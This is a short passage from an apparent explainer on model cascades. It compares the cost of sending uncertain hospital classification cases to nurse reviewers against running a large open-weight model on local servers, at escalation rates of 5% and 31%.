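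The second stage of a cascade can also be human reviewers or a large local model instead of a hosted one. If the hospital first discards the rewordings that leave the label unchanged, a 5% escalation rate leaves 1,000 uncertain cases, which nurses could judge for $2,500. At a 31% escalation rate, the nurses would cost $15,500, and a large open-weight model on the hospital's own servers might be the better choice.
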